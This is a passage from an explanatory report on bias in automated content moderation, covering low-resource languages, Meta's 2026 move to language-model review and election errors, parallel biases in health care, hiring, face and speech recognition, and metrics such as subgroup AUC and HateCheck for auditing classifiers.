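Other languages have the same problems but get less outside scrutiny. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. All four are low-resource languages, meaning they lack large, varied, high-quality datasets for training models. A language can be low-resource and still have tens of millions of speakers.

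To compare the four, *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) used a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. The table shows how many had experienced a removal or restriction and how many worried about removals.

| Language | Estimated speakers | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 80 million | 57.8% | 77.5% |
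| Quechua | 10 million | 42.2% | 69% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 100 million | 41.4% | 62% |
| Kiswahili | 80 million | 22.4% | 49.6% |

These percentages reflect respondents' own reports and are not error rates, because nobody checked whether the removed posts had broken a rule. The survey also had no English-speaking group for comparison. Many respondents thought that platforms wanted to silence them, but a survey can't establish a platform's motive. The study's interviews with moderators, technology company staff and language researchers reveal more about how mistakes happen.

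For the Maghrebi Arabic study, Elswah interviewed 14 people, including six current or former moderators. A researcher at a social media company said that models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic perform worse than those trained on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. One reason is that many North Africans write Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, a style known as Arabizi, or switch between Arabic and French within a sentence, and the datasets contain too few examples of either.

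The labels are unreliable too. Companies buy labelled data from outside firms, which often give any Arabic dialect to any Arabic-speaking annotator. Annotators may misread words from dialects they don't speak. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Slurs and insults also vary by dialect, and mislabelling them has more serious results.

Human moderators face the same mismatch. Moderators at Meta and TikTok said that they judged posts from anywhere in the Arab world, regardless of their own dialect, and that this caused many errors. One TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day and had between 20 seconds and a minute for each, which leaves little time to find out what an unfamiliar phrase means.

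Content creators in the region also noticed that Instagram immediately hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" (God is the greatest), which people say in prayer and to express joy, but which also appears in terrorist propaganda. This looks like the problem with "gay" in Wikipedia comments, where the model treated the word as a warning sign because its training set had too few harmless uses. A researcher whom Elswah interviewed blamed the mistake on the development team having no one who would have noticed it. No direct evidence from the model or its training data supports either explanation, and a simple keyword rule would produce the same result.

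Kiswahili poses a further problem because it is spoken in several countries. KICTANet's *Report*, which summarises CDT's Kiswahili study, Elswah's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024), describes how TikTok tried to account for local culture but was limited because most of its Kiswahili moderators were Kenyan. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead employs native moderators from each country. Elswah and colleagues found that JamiiForums users were largely satisfied, but they question whether a much larger platform could do the same. Automated tools have particular trouble with Sheng, a Kenyan mixture of Kiswahili, English and other languages. Mwanaspoti's *Why Kiswahili content moderation is nightmare for social media giants* reports that Sheng changes quickly and has many variants, so a model trained on Sheng posts may soon be out of date.

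A shortage of data can also lead to too little moderation, as with Quechua. Some users told Elswah and colleagues that they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often left Quechua unmoderated. Speakers therefore face fewer wrong removals, but they also have less protection from abuse in their own language, much like the targets of Hebrew abuse in 2021. The survey is also harder to interpret, because some of the removals that respondents reported may have involved posts in Spanish.

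### Language models replace reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced a change that could make separate classifiers for each language less important. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) said it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside firms for moderation. These systems use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and code words.

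This is an advantage for a language that never had a classifier. A platform in Meta's position in 2021 would not need to collect thousands of labelled Hebrew posts before it could detect anything. But a model that can process a language may still be much less accurate in it than in English, and the 98% figure measures only coverage. Language models lose accuracy even on dialects of English, as the previous sections described.

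Meta promised to use the new systems only where they had consistently outperformed existing methods, and to keep people in charge of the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. The change was still quick. In May the company announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in platform safety teams, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. By June, AI already did half of Meta's content review, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% of reviews for some types of violation by the end of the year, according to Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*.

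Employees described the results to The Guardian in November. In Harrison Dupré's account of that report, they said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts they should have left up. Some remaining teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users found it harder to get a mistake corrected. The employees were anonymous, and their colleagues had lost their jobs to automation. Their accounts include no error rates, but they match what moderators and researchers had told CDT about earlier systems.

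Meta responded that the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, the average quoted in the first section, and found 10% more violations. Both figures could be correct even if the employees are right about particular languages, as this table illustrates with invented numbers.

| Reviewed posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Larger languages (950,000) | 95,000 (10%) | 77,000 (8.1%) |
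| One smaller language (50,000) | 5,000 (10%) | 10,000 (20%) |
| All (1,000,000) | 100,000 (10%) | 87,000 (8.7%) |

The AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in the smaller language. Only 5% of the posts are in that language, so improvements elsewhere outweigh the additional mistakes. The average would look even better if the test left the smaller language out.

The improvement can also vary by type of rule-breaking. In March, Meta reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the later tests measured mistakes in the same way, an average improvement of 13% means that gains in other areas were much smaller, or that some areas got worse. Meta's statement doesn't include a breakdown by language or the human error rate it used to calculate the improvement.

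The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, opened an inquiry that will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board sees possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in low-resource languages, but also risks of built-in bias, invented facts, and poor understanding of sarcasm and coded language. It asked the public for evidence on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, and on how to audit the models. It plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.

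### Election errors in autumn 2026

Within weeks, Meta's automation made several public mistakes. On 17 October, the American protest movement No Kings held a national day of action to encourage early voting. Meta suspended the movement's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, when the events were at their height. According to Wallace, the account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not get back in for several hours.

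Meta first cited an unusual amount of activity, such as posts, shares or comments. The next day it said its network security systems had detected bursts of activity from a tool, built with Anthropic's Claude, that was reading profiles, posts and hashtags. Both explanations concern patterns of activity rather than the meaning of a post, so if either is correct, a toxicity classifier with biased labels was not involved.

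In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign cited, among other examples, an automatic translation that turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" (*futuro presidiário*) into "future president". Meta had also restricted Lula's advertising accounts under its fraud rules. The company blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. But the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not.

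On 15 October, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to give both campaigns the same treatment or face a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta listed 17 measures in its filing, including human review within two hours whenever its software restricted a campaign's advertising account. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. Prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate, which they saw as evidence against Meta's explanation.

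Nobody has shown that biased training data caused these mistakes, although it could have. A translation model might confuse *presidiário* with the far more common word for president, and a fraud classifier might have learned from examples that resembled Lula's advertisements. The cases do show that Meta's automation failed and that its safeguards did not correct the mistakes quickly. Meta's different explanations for the No Kings suspension make it harder to know why the automation failed.

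In *Oversight Board Statement On Protecting Election Integrity On Meta's Platforms*, the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error. It also asked why the movement's accounts were not in cross-check, a programme that requires human review before Meta acts against important accounts. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had called for public measures of Meta's election work. Meta still publishes mainly counts of activity, such as the number of accounts it has removed, which do not show how many removals were wrong.

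### From enforcement back to labels

A platform can also train its next classifier on its own moderation decisions. When a reviewer confirms that a post breaks a rule, the platform gains a labelled example at no extra cost. These decisions can number in the millions, and they are more recent and closer to the platform's rules than any public dataset.

Such labels exist only for posts that somebody reviewed. Reviewers mostly see what a classifier has flagged or a user has reported, so abuse that classifiers and users both miss is never labelled as abuse. A language without a classifier produces fewer labelled violations, which makes it harder to build one.

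User reports are also biased because some groups report more than others. About two-thirds of the people whom Elswah and colleagues surveyed had reported content. Some people in the Maghreb told Elswah that they used mass reporting campaigns against posts and accounts that they considered abusive but social media companies had left up. Their opponents can use the same tactic against harmless accounts. If a hurried reviewer who doesn't know the dialect agrees with the reports, the wrong decision becomes a training label.

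Appeals could correct some of these labels, but only for people who use them. Suppose half of the 10,000 people in the first group whose posts were wrongly removed appeal successfully, compared with a fifth of the 20,000 in the second group. If the platform corrects its training data after each successful appeal, 5,000 harmless posts from the first group and 16,000 from the second still have the wrong label. The second group now has 3.2 times as many wrong labels as the first, up from twice as many before the appeals. People who distrust a platform, or can't find an appeal process in their language, may well appeal less often.

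The most direct evidence that this happens at Meta is BSR's statement that the training data for the company's Arabic classifiers came from reviewers' assessments and "likely" reproduced their errors. BSR had access to internal material but gives no numbers. Meta neither confirms nor disputes the statement in its reply.

According to the CDT interviews, users in the Maghreb avoid detection with "algospeak", for example by leaving the dots off Arabic letters or using a watermelon emoji for the Palestinian flag. A researcher who had worked at a technology company told Elswah that users must keep inventing new forms, because platforms regularly retrain their models, which then learn the old ones. Recent posts therefore enter the training data, but their labels need not come from enforcement, since companies also buy labels from outside firms.

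Some enforcement mistakes can repeat without retraining. According to Paul, Meta keeps collections of images, phrases and videos that its tools use to flag and remove matching posts. One wrong entry affects every later post that matches it, as #AlAqsa did on the hashtag list.

There is less evidence about appeals. BSR reports that a successful appeal cancels the strike, but neither its review nor Meta's two replies establishes that the training label also changes. None of these sources traces a wrong removal into a later model's training data and shows that it caused new mistakes. Each step is plausible, and BSR's account makes the first likely, but the size of the effect is unknown.

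Labels also affect how Meta measures its success, because it estimates how common violations are by labelling samples of content. In late 2025 the estimated share of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The company has since begun to use AI for these estimates as well. If the model that labels the samples misses the same abuse in a language such as Quechua as the model that enforces the rules, that abuse will be absent from both the removals and the estimate of what remains.

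## Similar faults in health care, hiring, face analysis and speech recognition

Outsiders rarely see a platform's training data, labels and decisions together. In some other fields, researchers have had better access, or a firmer standard for what counts as a mistake, and have found the same kinds of faults.

### Health care costs as a label

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes of one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment, and a score above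 the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that expensive patients need the most help. But at the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

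A score *R* is calibrated for an outcome *Y* if patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white].

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs on average. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients had more chronic conditions on average than white patients with the same score. Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other barriers to care, including transport, work, mistrust of doctors and discrimination. A developer who checked the predictions only against costs would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a toxicity classifier can look accurate when developers test it against labels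 from the same annotators who labelled its training data.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models the same way on the same records, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
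|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The new label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%, and the model still captured most of the costs that the cost model did. The study is better known for its estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at that point. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a working model has to predict, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label alone can achieve.

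Doctors made the final decisions about most patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from each score band, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health from each band.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They then began working together, without payment, on a better label for a future version.

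Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because a patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. The Black patients had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. If some of their illnesses went unrecorded, the real gap in health was larger than the measured one.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men, according to five people who spoke to Reuters (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The team had trained 500 models, each for a particular job and location, on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. The models gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's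 colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

A shortage of women's résumés doesn't necessarily produce such a penalty. Suppose a company hired 10% of all applicants and also 10% of those whose résumés contained "women's". Those rates would not lead a model trained to predict who got hired to mark the word down, however rare it was. If the company had hired only 5% of the applicants whose résumés contained the word, the model could learn to mark it down.

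Amazon's models could, however, have marked down women's résumés simply because they were rare, if the models gave higher scores to résumés that resembled past ones. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, describes the problem this way in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. GPT-3's quality filter had a similar weakness. Dastin does not report which résumés Amazon's models treated as good examples, so either explanation is possible. Under both explanations, the models learned from the record of an industry that employed mostly men, which makes this a case of historical bias.

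Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but could not rule out that they would sort candidates unfairly in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The sources were anonymous and gave no error rates, so the story illustrates how the fault arises but is weak evidence of its size.

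Newer hiring software that uses language models has a version of this problem. The 19 models described earlier slightly favoured people with typically Black names but penalised writing in AAE, so an employer who audited one of them only by swapping names would have missed the larger bias. Kusner and Loftus (2020) had warned in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a person's identity are as easy to change as a name.

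### Faces missing from the photographs

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that classify a face as male or female. The photograph collections that researchers normally used for such tests contained few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist classified their skin types. The table shows the percentage of each group that the services misclassified.

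| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the two highest error rates are closer to guessing than to the rates for lighter-skinned men. Face++ did best on darker-skinned men, so skin type alone does not explain the pattern. Face++ may have tended to classify any dark-skinned face as male.

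An older test collection would have hidden much of this. IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, consisted of 59.4% lighter-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men and only 4.4% darker-skinned women. If IBM's service had made the same mistakes on that mixture, its overall error rate would have been

0.594 × 0.3% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.044 × 34.7% = 5.1%,

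less than half the 12.1% that it got on the more balanced collection.

The companies did not disclose their training photographs, so the cause is inferred from the results and the make-up of public collections. Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether poor image quality caused the errors, because cameras' default settings often suit lighter skin. They separately checked the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people with darker and lighter skin. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in those portraits and none of the other people in them.

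Within seven months of receiving the results, all three companies had released new versions. When the test was repeated in August 2018, the gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The portraits were the same, so their quality could not have made better results impossible. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data, but did not publish enough detail to separate its effect from that of other changes. Amazon's service, which was not in the first test, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

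Progress at classifying sex doesn't guarantee progress at recognising individuals, which is what police use face analysis for. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody images, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

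The results depended on the threshold for declaring a match. At 0.8, searches for volunteers who were not in the collection returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, although only 60 Black women took part. At 0.9, there were no false matches for any group, but the software found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the collection, compared with 91% of white and 98% of Asian volunteers. The stricter threshold removed the disparity in false matches but left one in correct matches, and the same can happen when a platform raises its threshold for removing posts.

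Police were using version 5.5 of the software when the current version was 5.9, and the vendor, Cognitec, said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* quotes the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, as saying it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. But better software alone would not have solved the problem, because police forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects and had successfully lobbied to use the biased one, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

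A test can also show "no statistically significant bias" because it recorded too few mistakes to compare groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that checks faces in live video against a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, false alert rates did not differ significantly between groups, but only three volunteers set off false alerts, even with a watchlist of 180,000 images. At thresholds of 50 or lower, there were enough false alerts to compare, and the rates differed significantly by sex and ethnicity.

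### Voices missing from the recordings

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and sex and the length of the clip, and compared the software's transcripts with human ones. Their measure was the word error rate,

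WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* count the words that the software replaced, left out or added, and *N* is the number of words in the human transcript.

The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate (0.27 and 0.15) and Apple's the least (0.45 and 0.23), but both made nearly twice as many mistakes with Black speakers. These averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is useless, the systems failed on 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

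Speech recognition systems combine an acoustic model, which learns from recordings, with a language model, which learns from text which words are likely to follow each other. Koenecke and colleagues looked for the fault in each. Vocabulary did not explain it, because the vocabulary of Google's system, for example, included at least 98.6% of the words each group used. Word order did not seem to explain it either, though they tested three public language models in place of the companies' own. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers', which means the Black speakers' words were easier to predict. Some AAE grammar was harder to predict, with a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" compared with 67 for "he's a pastor", but the Black speakers used fewer different words, which probably made up for this.

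The remaining possible cause was the sound of the speech. The researchers found 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same sex and similar age had said in identical words. Error rates were still 1.5 (Google) to 2.3 (Apple) times as high for the Black speakers. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the acoustic models had probably learned from too few recordings of Black speakers, though they could not inspect the training recordings.

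The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so region could account for part of the gap. Differences among the Black speakers suggest that dialect matters more. In Rochester, New York, where they used the fewest features of African American English, the median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.15 and 0.18 at the two Californian sites. In Princeville, North Carolina, where they used the most, it was 0.38. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tapes, which may explain some of the errors there. The tests date from 2019 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to how accurate current systems are.

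These transcription errors affect moderation when a platform converts a video's speech to text and runs a classifier on the text. If errors fall on words at random, with the word error rate as the chance of getting each word wrong, a five-word threat would be transcribed correctly 35% of the time at a rate of 0.19 (0.81⁵) and 12% of the time at 0.35 (0.65⁵). A classifier can recognise a threat with a word missing, but it has less information to use.

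A transcript can also make a harmless remark look abusive. If the software turns "he a pastor" into either "he's a pastor" or "he a bastard", the word error rate is one in three, but a toxicity classifier might flag the second version. The first could help the speaker by removing a sign of AAE that the classifier associates with abuse. Koenecke and colleagues removed swear words before counting mistakes because the five systems handled them differently, so their figures don't measure how often transcription adds or hides the words that matter most to a moderator.

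### Labels that an outside fact can check

Obermeyer and colleagues use "problem formulation" to mean the step in which developers turn a vague aim, such as finding the patients who need help, into something a dataset records. Moderation needs the same step, but critics have less evidence for checking whether the recorded measure fits the aim.

| System | What the training data or label records | What an auditor can check it against |
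|---|---|---|
| Health care | Spending | Diagnoses and blood tests |
| Hiring | Past applicants' résumés | Job performance, but only of people who were hired |
| Face matching | Which photographs show the same person | The volunteers' known identities |
| Speech recognition | Human transcripts | The recording |
| Toxicity classification | Annotators' votes | Other people's judgements |

The checks in the upper rows also involve choices. No single number measures health, and Koenecke and colleagues had to decide how to spell words before counting mistakes. But a blood test does not depend on anyone's opinion of the patient, and a sceptic can replay a recording. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it counted chronic conditions in its own data and reached the same conclusion. By contrast, a platform that dislikes an audit of its toxicity classifier can dispute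 the auditor's labels.

Hiring resembles moderation more closely. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, just as a platform learns little about the posts it wrongly removed unless their writers appeal. Both can build up years of decisions without finding out which rejections or removals were mistakes.

Toxicity labels are also harder to repair because there is no outside fact to check them against. The hospital's records already contained a better label than cost, so the researchers could retrain the model and measure the improvement. A moderation dataset usually contains only the annotators' votes, so to replace them a developer has to ask other people and decide whose answers count.

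Some moderation mistakes are nearly as easy to prove as a wrong transcript. An announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival, for example, is not abusive by any reasonable standard. Auditors can also compare sentences that mean the same thing, as Koenecke and colleagues compared identical phrases. Perspective gives very different scores to "I saw him yesterday" and its AAE equivalent, which is hard to defend if toxicity is defined by meaning, though a publisher that bans swearing might accept the higher score. Such comparisons are least useful for reclaimed slurs, because people disagree about whether the reclaimed and original uses mean the same thing.

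## How skew is measured

The tests an auditor can run depend largely on access. A developer can read the training data and its labels, while an outside researcher can usually only send texts to a moderation service and record the results. A system can pass one test and fail another, so the choice of test affects whether the auditor finds a skew.

### Counting labels in the training data

In the simplest audit, which needs no model, the auditor divides the rate of toxicity among posts that mention a group by the rate among all posts. For the word "gay" in Wikipedia comments, this ratio was about six.

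*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives the counts for 1.8 million online comments. Crowd-workers read 450,000 of them and recorded which identities each mentioned. They could recognise phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity terms would miss.

| Identity mentioned | Comments | Labelled toxic | Ratio |
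|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| Female | 53,429 | 13.7% | 1.7 |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.0% | 1.9 |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.3% | 2.7 |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.8% | 2.8 |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.4% | 3.5 |

The figure for heterosexual people is surprising because comments on Wikipedia's talk pages that contained the word "heterosexual" were less toxic than average. An audit of one collection is therefore unreliable evidence about another.

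A developer can use these counts to spot an association that a model might learn, but the counts don't show whether the model learned it or why the ratio is high. People may have attacked gay people in those comments, or annotators may have mislabelled harmless ones.

### Error rates by group

An auditor measures skew in a system's decisions by running it on labelled posts and comparing false positive and false negative rates across groups. The comparison can be a difference or a ratio. Proebsting and colleagues prefer the ratio because it reveals disparities between small rates. False positive rates of 0.1% and 0.3% are only 0.2 percentage points apart, but one group loses three times the share of its permitted posts.

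*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) compared services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with Perspective, using four existing datasets and about five million queries. One dataset, ToxiGen, consists of machine-written texts, some harmless and some hateful, with the hate mostly implicit. Google's service flagged 39.1% of ToxiGen's harmless texts. It flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

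A gap that large is hard to explain without bias, but smaller gaps are less certain evidence of it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the method assumes the labels are right and the posts about each group are equally difficult to classify. If a dataset contains more borderline posts about Muslims than about women, a detector will make more mistakes about Muslims even if it treats both groups alike.

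The sample must also be large enough. With *n* permitted posts from a group, the standard error of its false positive rate is

√[FPR × (1 − FPR) / *n*].

With 200 permitted posts per group, the difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10% is not quite statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Audits that divide a dataset by group, and then again by dialect or topic, soon end up with samples this small.

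### Comparing scores without a threshold

Error rates also depend on the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. With a lower threshold, it would have caught more hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, which means it ranked the texts fairly well. Many of its misses came from where the threshold was set.

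A good AUC within each group can still hide a skew between groups. Borkan and colleagues therefore divide the test set into comments that mention a group *g* and all the others, which they call the background. They then calculate

subgroup AUC = P(toxic comment about *g* scores higher than harmless comment about *g*),

BPSN AUC = P(toxic background comment scores higher than harmless comment about *g*),

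BNSP AUC = P(toxic comment about *g* scores higher than harmless background comment).

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic. A low BPSN AUC suggests false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC suggests false negatives.

Borkan and colleagues tested an early and a later version of Perspective on sentences that Dixon and colleagues had built from templates. For sentences with "homosexual", the early version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, so it separated toxic sentences with the word from harmless ones well. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher, more often than not, than a toxic sentence without the word. No single threshold could therefore have worked for both sentences with the word and sentences without it. Jigsaw trained the later version with extra harmless examples, and its BPSN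 AUC was 0.91.

AUC only detects a shift in scores that is large enough to put harmless and toxic comments in the wrong order. For smaller shifts, Borkan and colleagues use the average equality gap. For harmless comments it is

½ − P(harmless background comment scores higher than harmless comment about *g*).

The gap is zero if neither group tends to score higher, and 0.5 if the comments about *g* always score higher. For "gay", it barely changed from 0.48 to 0.47 between the two versions, although the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84. In the later version, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than about 97% of other harmless sentences. A platform that removes only the highest-scoring comments might never notice this skew, but one that sorts comments by score for review would.

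If a model's scores for a group have the usual average but are more spread out, all five measures may miss the difference. They also don't give the error rate at the threshold a platform uses.

An earlier measure, pinned AUC, mixes a group's comments with an equal number from the whole test set and calculates one AUC for the mixture. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes how to rank groups by this measure, with the lowest value indicating the most bias. But the measure's inventors found that its value changes with the share of toxic comments in each group. Hartmann and colleagues still used it in 2025, after balancing hateful and harmless texts within each group, which should remove most of that problem.

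### Swapping the identity term

An auditor can avoid differences between the groups' posts by changing only the identity term. If *s* is the score and the sentences are neutral, the gap for a group *g* is the average over all sentences of

*s*(sentence naming *g*) − *s*(same sentence naming a comparison group).

An auditor can measure skew by changing only the group named in a sentence and comparing the model's scores. For example, "My neighbour is Muslim" and "My neighbour is Christian" should get the same score. The auditor needs no annotators or access to the model's internal workings, only permission to send it sentences. Hartmann and colleagues used 34 neutral pairs of terms, with the dominant group as the comparison.

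The method assumes that the swap leaves everything else unchanged, but this is often false for all but the plainest sentences. "I'm proud to be gay" and "I'm proud to be straight" have the same grammar but different histories, and a moderator could reasonably react differently to them. Restricting the test to neutral sentences avoids this but leaves out most of the posts that are hard to moderate.

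Templates can also make a model look better than it is. When Borkan and colleagues tested the two versions of Perspective on real comments, they found more bias than on the templates, and the later version improved much less on the earlier one once they included long comments. Developers can also train a model on templates, as OpenAI did, and the model may then do better on sentences of that form than on others.

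### Functional tests

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech detectors one function at a time, as software engineers often test programs. Its 29 tests are based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate, such as threats and misspelled insults. The other 11 contain harmless posts that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it.

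Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 posts, with nearly perfect agreement (kappa = 0.93). Röttger and colleagues removed the few unclear posts and others built from the same templates, which left 3,728. They ran the suite on two BERT models, one trained on the Hatebase set and one on the Founta set, and on two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of posts that each system classified correctly in five of the tests.

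| Test | BERT, Hatebase | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

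SiftNinja's high scores on harmless posts are misleading, since it caught only 9% of the hateful posts in the whole suite. It got "No Muslim deserves to die" right mainly because it flagged very little. An overall accuracy score would also be misleading, because 69% of the posts are hateful, so a system that flagged everything would score higher than either copy of BERT (63.2% and 60.2%).

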